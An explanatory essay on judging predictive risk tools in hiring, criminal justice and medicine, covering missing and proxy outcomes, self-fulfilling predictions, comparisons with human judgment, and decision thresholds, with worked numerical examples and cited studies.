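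Bounds that assume nothing about the missing outcomes are often wide. The employer saw 100 good workers among 200 hires and knows nothing about the other 800 applicants, so anywhere from 100 to 900 of the 1,000 could be good. Suppose another recruiter hires 600 people from a similar pool of 1,000, and 180 of them do well. That pool must contain between 180 and 580 good applicants. If the two pools are alike, the tool missed between 80 and 480 good people, and its sensitivity is between 17% and 56%. The employer now knows that the tool missed some good applicants, but it could still be worse than a lottery, which would find about 20% of them by choosing 200 applicants at random.

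The most direct remedy is to accept some low scorers at random. If the employer hires 80 of the 800 people it would have rejected and 10 of them do well, it can estimate that 12.5% of the 800 would do well, give or take about 7 points, or roughly 40 to 160 people. But it will also have made 70 disappointing hires. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that such samples are very costly for lenders, because they have to lend to high-risk people they would normally refuse. A parole board could not reasonably release prisoners it considers dangerous just to collect this data.

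An institution can learn about the outcomes missing from its record at lower cost by choosing whom to try. For *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman built a résumé screener that gives extra credit to candidates whose prospects are uncertain, such as those from groups the firm has rarely hired. They tested it on recruiting data from a Fortune 500 company. Compared with the company's existing practice, it selected a more diverse group of candidates for interview, and those candidates were more likely to be hired eventually. They found that conventional algorithms also raised the hiring rate but did not increase diversity.

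### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

That study measured a candidate's quality by whether the company eventually hired the person. The company's own staff decide whom to hire, so hiring is at best a proxy for how well someone would do the work. Developers use a proxy in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is easier to record. Even if an institution records the proxy for everyone, the record may be misleading.

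Arrests are a proxy for offences. Suppose 40% of released prisoners reoffend in each of two towns, but the police arrest half of the reoffenders in one town and a quarter in the other. The re-arrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A model that predicts these rates is perfectly calibrated for arrests in both towns, but it makes prisoners from the first town look twice as likely to reoffend as prisoners from the second, when both groups are equally likely to.

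It is hard to guess which way predictions will err when arrests stand in for offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the chance of arrest for a violent crime varied substantially by type of offence and by place. For assault and robbery, it was generally higher for white offenders. One possible explanation is that police put fewer resources into the least serious violent crimes against black victims. A tool trained on arrests for these crimes might therefore understate black offenders' risk, whereas the usual worry is that it would overstate it. The paper also warns of severe underestimates of sex offenders' risk.

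Developers can test a proxy against a second outcome. Coston and colleagues describe the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse by the chance that the child will later be placed in foster care. Researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries, and argued that placement was therefore a reasonable proxy for harm. This is better evidence than the placement figures alone, but it is not conclusive, because the second outcome may have the same faults as the first. For example, people might be more likely to notice a child's injury if the authorities already know the family.

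A clear case of a model that accurately predicted the wrong outcome comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that chose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. The study used the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

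The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their costs in the next. It predicted costs well for both black and white patients, so an auditor who checked calibration by race would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 on average the next year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

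But the programme was meant for patients with complex health needs. At the score that gave automatic entry, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A condition is counted only if a doctor has diagnosed it, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients, partly because black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are.

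To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatic entrants who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then built three models from the same data, changing only the outcome. The table shows whom each put in its top 3%.

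| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and none did badly on the others. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used products by how well they predicted costs. A buyer who judged these models the same way would have chosen the one that selected the fewest black patients.

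Doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Changing the outcome being predicted worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A version it developed with the researchers, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

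More data of the same kind would have made the cost predictions more precise without fixing the problem. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and argue that auditors should ask who chose the outcome and why. An audit that starts after that choice can only check how well the model predicts the outcome its developers chose.

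### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A record can also mislead because the prediction affects what happens. If a high risk score leads to closer supervision, the supervision may prevent an offence, which makes the prediction look wrong, or it may reveal an offence that nobody would otherwise have noticed, which makes it look right.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its AUC goes up. Their example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer, because of the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest. Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital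 withdraws it from the people it helps.

Suppose the hospital has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones, and has always given everyone radiotherapy. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, survival would still be 60% in the slow group but would drop to 20% in the fast group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-tumour patients treated |
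|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Total deaths | 500 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two scores, AUC is the average of two percentages: the percentage of survivors who had the higher score and the percentage of patients who died who had the lower score. Both are 60% under the old policy, and they rise to 75% (300 of 400) and 67% (400 of 600) under the new one. The new policy causes 100 extra deaths, all among patients with the lower score, so the model now separates the two groups better. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

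A model's record can also look poor because the model helped patients. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in 1,000 people who have had no preventive treatment. Half are at 40% risk and half at 20%, which gives an AUC of 0.62. Doctors then treat the high-risk half with a drug that halves their risk. Now both halves have a 20% rate, 100 people have avoided a heart attack, and AUC has fallen to 0.50. AUC alone can't show whether a model failed or its alerts helped, and a hospital that withdrew this model because of its poor record would bring the heart attacks back. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this effect as a possible explanation for disappointing results such as those of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan.

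Checking calibration would reveal both changes. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but the hospital would observe 20%. If its statisticians mistook this for ordinary drift, they would recalibrate the model to predict 20%. The model would then have a higher AUC than before and perfect calibration, and patients would continue to die for lack of treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcome it predicts. The model makes the same prediction for each kind of patient before and after, and that prediction equals the outcome rate both times, so the two rates must be equal. Either doctors treat these patients as they did before, or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome.

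Such a model could still be useful. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow-tumour patients, survival would have stayed the same, the model would have remained calibrated, and 500 people would have avoided the side effects. The proof assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the model distinguishes patients by a single yes-or-no characteristic. In a model with broader score bands, gains for some patients could cancel out losses for others with the same score.

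The result about AUC rests on similarly simple assumptions, including that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Under those assumptions, though, it doesn't require unusual treatments, since some harmful policies raised AUC by more than 0.1 in simulations with moderate treatment effects. In practice, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. That may well be right for those patients, but a good AUC doesn't show that it is.

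### Which records avoid these faults

To avoid selective labels, an institution needs outcomes for everyone the system scored, or for a random sample of those it would normally turn away. A silent test in a hospital comes close to covering everyone, because staff treat patients as usual and most outcomes appear in the records whatever the score was. In a silent test of a hiring tool, the employer still sees outcomes only for the people it hires.

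A silent test also keeps the scores from influencing the outcomes, but it only measures outcomes under the old policy. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would have measured an AUC of 0.60 and perfect calibration, and would have gone ahead with the model. To learn what the new policy does, the hospital would have to compare patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors don't, ideally in a randomised trial.

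No study design removes the problem of proxies. Even a randomised trial of a bail tool can't measure offending directly if it counts arrests. Avoiding the problem requires an outcome that matters in itself and is recorded reliably for everyone. Death within 30 days of an operation nearly meets that standard. Reoffending on bail falls far short, because detained defendants have little chance to offend, the police don't discover every offence, and the conditions a judge sets for release may change what a defendant does.

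## Do AI systems predict and decide better than people?

Judges without a risk score still have to decide which defendants to detain, and doctors without a model still have to decide whom to examine. They rely on their own predictions, which are also sometimes wrong, although hardly anyone counts how often. A tool with a mediocre track record may therefore be worth using if people do worse without it.

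A tool can predict better than people and still be too inaccurate for some decisions. Suppose that officials had to pick 200 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, and that 60 of those they picked later had the outcome. Of the 200 people the tool picked, 100 had the outcome. That much improvement is a good reason to use the tool to fill 200 places on a support programme, but it does not justify detaining 200 people when half of them would be false alarms.

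*When is automated decision making legitimate?* objects to comparing AI systems with individual human judgment. Lenders, employers and universities usually make important decisions through formal rules and procedures, partly because individual judgment is unreliable. An applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in a credit file, but may have no way to report it when software makes the decision. On this view, an AI system should be compared with the whole procedure it would replace, including the mistakes that procedure catches.

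### Formulas against experts

The claim that formulas predict behaviour at least as well as experts goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty comparisons and found that experts had won hardly any of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes the two methods by how they combine information. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues, while in mechanical prediction a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

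*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the best-known summary of the evidence. It found that mechanical predictions of health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average than human judgement. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate, which still favours mechanical prediction in practice because it costs less to apply and gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

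Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview. This weakens the objection that many of these studies gave the expert and the formula the same file, whereas a working psychologist also meets the patient. Another objection is that formulas can miss exceptions, as in Meehl's example of a professor who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will predict that he goes tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict better. Such exceptions are real, but people who are allowed to override a formula can also see exceptions where there are none.

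The average also covers many different formulas and tasks, so it doesn't show that a particular tool does better than the staff of a particular hospital. The staff may know how their patients differ from those whose data was used to build the tool.

### COMPAS against people on the internet

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider it at sentencing. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether they would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave only sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. On average, people were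 right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

Pooling people's answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. A simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%. The formula's result is a more serious problem for COMPAS than the lay people's result, because COMPAS has 137 features and seems to gain almost nothing from the other 135.

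*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* defended the score, replying that the algorithm was more accurate than individual people and as accurate as a group of 20. Both sides were largely describing the same numbers. A defendant normally faces one judge, so the comparison with individuals is more relevant, but the algorithm's lead of 3 percentage points there is small.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. The descriptions of defendants contained little except the most predictive facts. Because 48% of the defendants were rearrested, people who overestimated risk lost little accuracy.

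The researchers repeated the test with 645 people, some of whom received no feedback, and added less common outcomes. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the Florida defendants in the original study. Its last column gives the share that would be correct if every prediction were "no rearrest".

| Outcome | Base rate | People, no feedback | People, with feedback | COMPAS | Predicting nobody |
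|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 52% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

For violent crime, COMPAS was 29 percentage points more accurate than people who got no feedback, but no more accurate than predicting that nobody would be arrested. Without feedback, participants kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. Someone who compared COMPAS only with these participants would have taken their overestimates as evidence that the tool was skilled.

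Ranking is a fairer test here because a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone can't rank anyone. Participants read descriptions of probationers covering ten risk factors, including work and substance use. Of these probationers, 9% went back to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, an existing tool, and 80% for the researchers' own regression. Richer descriptions improved the regression's rankings but hardly helped the participants.

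None of the participants was a judge. Judges have experience and hear from lawyers, but they also see irrelevant details that may mislead them. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which risk tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did, so their own results probably don't depend on using amateurs. They also propose that judges record their risk estimates and later learn what happened. This feedback could correct a habit of overestimating risk, though improving how judges rank defendants might be harder.

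### How predictable are people's lives?

A tool can predict better than every human judge and still get most of what matters wrong if the outcome is hard to predict. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams data from a long-running study of American families with children born around 2000 and asked them to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades and whether the family was evicted.

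For grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's life up to age nine. They could train their models on 2,121 children whose grades they knew. The organisers scored the predictions for other children with

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than predicting the average for every child, and 1 if its predictions are perfect. The best model scored 0.19, which means that its squared error was 19% smaller than if it had predicted the average, and its typical error only about 10% smaller. Across the six outcomes, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. A prediction's error also depended far more on which family it was about than on which technique produced it.

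To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = variation among people with identical records + error in estimating those people's average

Better algorithms and more families can reduce the estimation error. They can't reduce the variation among people whose records are identical.

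Some of that variation came from events after age nine. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy the researchers call Charles, who got 1.75. In the term the study measured, he was attending an online school from the family basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. In other cases the survey had missed something or recorded it too crudely. A girl called Hennessey chose the lowest of four options for closeness to her mother, "not very close", which didn't capture that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

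More questions might have captured Hennessey's home life, but fewer children would then have had matching answers. Nobody who knew Charles at nine could have foreseen the basement. The Challenge also didn't compare the models with teachers or social workers, so it provides no evidence that people would have done better.

### A contest with millions of records

Training on far more people has not solved the problem. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, describe a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some used official registers with a training set of about 4 million people, while others used a detailed survey whose training set had known outcomes for only 987 people.

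| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who had a child that the model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of those predicted to have a child who did | 55% | 91% |
| Combined score (F1) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The comparison somewhat favors the survey, because births were more common in that sample and the test included only 395 people. But when the researchers applied both models to the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error. On the registers, a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) and a large language model fine-tuned on life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

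The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and 38% of the submitted models beat it. When an institution looks for the best human alternative to an algorithm, the person whose future is being predicted may know more than any official. Asking that person works less well when they have a reason to lie, as they do at a parole hearing.

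Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which age, partnership and intentions determined who tried to have a child, while conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were partly random. Even with all the relevant facts, a model would have scored 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 on the registers, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The real models scored well below these limits, so better information could still help. But the simulation left out other kinds of chance, such as losing a job or a partner, so the true limits may be lower.

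### Language models that imitate a particular person

A digital twin here is a language model that is given a person's earlier answers and then answers new questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that built twins from interviews and surveys. Because people don't always repeat their own answers when asked again, the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency, which gave 86%. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins given only a person's demographic details reached 74%, so most of the score did not depend on knowing the individual.

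Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

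| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 75% is only two percentage points better than the 73% achieved by a model given no information about the person. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people's answers. The twins were not especially good at predicting group averages either. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as accurate as the average from ten real people.

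*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also found that a low average error does not prove that a model has captured the individual. In most of its personality tests, models stayed close to how people generally score, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

Making better use of a person's earlier answers can improve predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, got 56% to 57% of new answers exactly right when it read the full survey, and about 62% when it received a summary of what mattered for the question. These studies used older or smaller models than the best of late 2026, which may do better. But even a much more capable model would need information that distinguishes the person from others with similar answers, and the contests on grades and births suggest that this information is often missing.

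### Health models trained on large record collections

Medical records contain more useful information about future illness than surveys do about school grades. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Delphi-2M, on the medical histories of about 400,000 British volunteers. It works much like a language model, but predicts a person's next diagnosis and its timing instead of the next word. Its AUC averaged about 0.76 across more than 1,000 diseases, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead.

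Delphi-2M's predicted disease rates closely matched the observed number of cases in each age group, but its predictions for individuals were much less accurate. The researchers had it simulate the future health of about 63,600 people from age 60 and compared the simulations with what happened. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% when the simulation used only age and sex.

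That figure makes the model look worse than it is, because each simulation is one random draw from many possible futures. If a person's risk of a disease really is 30%, a simulation that gives them the disease will be wrong 70% of the time, however good the estimate. A doctor would use the 30% estimate, not the simulated diagnosis. For diabetes, though, Delphi-2M did worse than HbA1c, a single blood test that doctors already use.

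Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, has trained a model on a much larger database of more than 300 million patients, described in *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026). The model simulates what happens to a patient next, so hospitals can use it for many outcomes without training a separate model for each. Its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 for new asthma in children, and from 0.82 to 0.94 for death among adults in different kinds of care. Most of the developers work for Epic, and they call for checks of local calibration and studies of whether the predictions are useful in practice.

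### Does using the prediction help?

An accurate prediction helps only if someone can act on it. Si and colleagues point out that even an accurate model of who will develop psychosis could do little good, because doctors have few effective ways to prevent it. A tool may also be impractical. General practitioners reported that filling in CanRisk, which estimates the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, took longer than a normal appointment.

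An impact study compares decisions or outcomes with and without the prediction. Si and colleagues call such studies "concerningly scarce", even for tools in routine use. Without one, the tool's benefit is an estimate of what would happen if people followed it. Lundberg and colleagues cite the best-known example, an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges with an algorithm in bail decisions could reduce the number of people detained before trial by 40% without increasing crime. But most courts give an algorithm's score to a judge, who is free to ignore it.

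Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested that arrangement in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw the defendant's Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk of missing court or committing a new offence. Seeing the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour. A later analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following them automatically would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions. The trial shows that a court can adopt a risk score and get little benefit from it, but it covered only one county and a simple points-based tool, so it doesn't refute the estimate for a more complex algorithm.

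Randomised trials of medical alerts have had mixed results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a Taiwanese trial in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Fewer patients died within 90 days when doctors received the warnings, and most of the difference was among patients the software rated high-risk. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021) describes an American trial of alerts about kidney damage that laboratory results had already revealed. The alerts did not reduce deaths, dialysis or worsening of the damage overall, and at the non-teaching hospitals more patients died in the group with alerts. These alerts were correct, so making them more accurate would not have improved the results.

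### When a person can overrule the tool

The same tool can lead to different results depending on what its users do. Suppose an official reviews the 200 people flagged in the 1,000-person example, of whom 100 will have the outcome, and clears 40 of them. If the official knows something the tool doesn't, perhaps 35 of the 40 would not have had the outcome. That leaves 160 flagged people, 95 of them correctly flagged, and raises the positive predictive value from 50% to 59%. If the official is only guessing, about 20 of the 40 will have the outcome. The predictive value then stays at 50%, but sensitivity falls from 50% to 40%.

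The official can also override the tool more often for one group than for another. Suppose 100 of the flagged people are men and 100 are women, with 50 false alarms in each group. If the official clears 40 of the women at random and none of the men, about 30 women and 50 men remain wrongly flagged. An audit of the tool would find equal numbers of false alarms, but the official's decisions would treat the two groups differently.

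The opposite mistake is overreliance, or following a tool despite good reason not to. In the example, the tool misses 100 people who will have the outcome. An official working alone might have noticed 30 of them. If the official treats the absence of a flag as an all-clear and stops looking, those 30 go unnoticed, while the tool's own record stays the same. Si and colleagues warn that software running permanently inside a records system can encourage such reliance.

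Telling staff that their own judgment is no better than a coin toss, as Dutch probation training did, makes them more likely to rely too heavily on the tool. An institution can measure overreliance by having staff write down their own estimate before they see the tool's score, and later comparing the estimate, the score and the final decision with the outcome. This shows when staff changed their minds and whether the change was an improvement. The Dutch records can't show this, because officers see the score first.

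## How much more evidence should higher stakes demand?

Someone has to decide how high a risk must be before the institution acts, whether officials follow a tool or overrule it. A track record can't settle this threshold, because it doesn't show how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that acting on someone who would not have had the outcome does an amount of harm a, and that failing to act on someone who does have it does an amount of harm b. If the probability of the outcome is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and not acting has an expected cost of pb. Acting is better when

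pb > (1 − p)a, or equivalently p > a/(a + b)

In the example of 1,000 people, the tool's positive predictive value is 50%, so acting on a flag is worthwhile if b is at least as large as a. In the town where the base rate is 10%, the positive predictive value is 31%, so acting is worthwhile only if b is at least 2.25 times a.

A threshold also shows how someone weighs the two mistakes. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

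The harm b includes only what acting would prevent, so a less effective treatment is justified only at a higher predicted risk. Suppose a drug prevents one in ten heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. It is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented one in five, the threshold would be 5%.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same rule to judge a whole tool. For a threshold t and a group of n people,

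net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

The last factor equals a/b, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of missed cases. Acting on nobody always scores zero. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 people.

| Threshold | Harm of a miss relative to a false alarm | Follow the tool | Act on everyone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 0.089 | 0.111 | Everyone |
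| 20% | 4 times | 0.075 | 0 | Tool |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 0.033 | −0.333 | Tool |
| 60% | 0.67 times | −0.050 | −1.000 | Nobody |

A net benefit of 0.075 is equivalent to correctly flagging 75 of the 1,000 people with no false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, though, the institution should ignore the tool and act on everyone, because even the people it doesn't flag have a 12.5% risk.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that this holds generally. Following a model beats acting on nobody exactly when the outcome rate among flagged people is above the threshold, and beats acting on everyone exactly when the rate among unflagged people is below it. This tool is therefore useful only for thresholds between 12.5% and 50%, meaning that a miss is one to seven times as bad as a false alarm. In the town with the lower base rate, it is useful when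 a miss is roughly 2 to 16 times as bad. These ranges can't be read from the AUC, which is 0.69 in both towns. This helps explain why Van Calster and colleagues consider a measure such as net benefit essential in any report on a medical model.

### When is it worth waiting for more cases?

If a and b both double, the threshold stays the same. Higher stakes still justify collecting more evidence, because choosing the wrong policy would do twice as much harm.

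Someone who has to choose immediately should pick the option with the better average result, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues compare this to choosing between two bus routes home, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. Uncertainty matters when the person can learn more before choosing.

Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, calculate what that chance is worth. They tested a model that predicts death after a heart attack on 500 American patients, using a threshold of 2% for more aggressive treatment. Its net benefit was 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone that way. By resampling the 500 patients, they estimated a 76% chance that using the model really was the better policy and a 24% chance that treating everyone was. They then calculated

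value of perfect information = average net benefit if one always knew the best policy − net benefit of the policy that looks best now

The result was 0.0005 per patient. Over the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that is equivalent to missing 400 patients who will die, or treating 19,600 patients unnecessarily. For a hospital with 200 heart attack patients a year, it is equivalent to missing one such patient every ten years. The same uncertainty can therefore justify another study for a national guideline but not for one hospital. No real study removes all uncertainty, so *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation of risk prediction models* (2024) extends the method to estimate the expected gain from a study of a given size.

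The number of cases needed also depends on how close the result is to the threshold. If the observed positive predictive value is 50% and the threshold is 40%, about 100 flagged people are enough for a 95% confidence interval that excludes the threshold. If the threshold is 48%, it takes about 2,400.

Waiting for evidence is more valuable when an action can't be undone. Suppose a hospital is considering giving 200 flagged patients a preventive treatment for the next five years. Each year of treatment does 1 unit of harm to a patient who doesn't need it and 1.5 units of good to one who does, so treatment does more good than harm only if over 40% of the patients need it. The share who need it (the positive predictive value) is equally likely to be 60% or 30%, and a study due in a year will show which. Treating all 200 patients gains 100 units a year if the share is 60% and loses 50 if it is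 30%, an average gain of 25.

| Expected gain over five years | Start now | Wait a year for the study |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that patients can stop taking | 225 | 200 |
| An operation that surgeons can't reverse | 125 | 200 |

The hospital should start the drug now, because it can stop if the study gives the lower figure. It should wait before operating, but waiting harms patients who need the operation. If the study were going to take more than two and a half years, operating now would be better even though the operation can't be undone.

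### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to judge whether it is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

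Heather Douglas developed the argument with the example of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers had to decide how strong the statistical evidence must be before concluding that it caused cancer in laboratory animals. A lenient standard would produce more false alarms and unnecessary costs for industry, while a strict one would miss more real dangers to public health. Douglas concluded that researchers should weigh these consequences when setting the standard.

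One objection to the argument from inductive risk is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports it. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject the argument from inductive risk. They separate whether evidence meets scientific standards from whether it is enough to act on. They want to keep social values out of the first question, partly because disagreements about values are harder to resolve than disagreements about evidence.

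Their distinction is useful for risk tools. The developers of OxRec can estimate a 35% risk, with a margin of error, without deciding how bad a new offence would be, but they can't set the boundary between "medium" and "high" without a view about how much risk is a lot. Values can also affect the percentage, for example when developers choose which outcome to predict. Biddle (2022) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that machine-learning systems are value-laden much as human decisions are, because designing them requires human choices.

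### Who decides how bad each mistake is?

The institution that sets a threshold often doesn't bear the harm from both kinds of mistake. A bad hire harms the employer, but when the employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, much of the harm falls on the applicant. An employer that counts only its own losses will set a stricter threshold than one that also counts the applicant's.

In Philadelphia, Berk and colleagues built a model to predict which people on probation or parole would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees* (2017) reports that slightly more than 1% of them were. The city's probation department decided that missing a future killer was worse than supervising someone too closely, and the researchers built this preference into the model. It identified 43%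 of the people who were later charged and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest.

At a base rate of 1%, that means about 16 false alarms for every correct flag. If closer supervision always prevented the killing, it would be worthwhile as long as a killing was more than 16 times as bad as unnecessary supervision, and few people would dispute that it is. If supervision prevented only one killing in fifty, a killing would have to be about 800 times as bad. The bureau points out that without an evaluation, nobody could know whether the supervision reduced killings. The department's judgment may well have been right, but an agency that gets blamed for killings and not for unnecessary supervision has a reason to prefer false alarms to missed killings.

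In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked members of the public to imagine both being jailed and being a victim of crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Respondents who had been jailed or been victims of crime gave similar answers.

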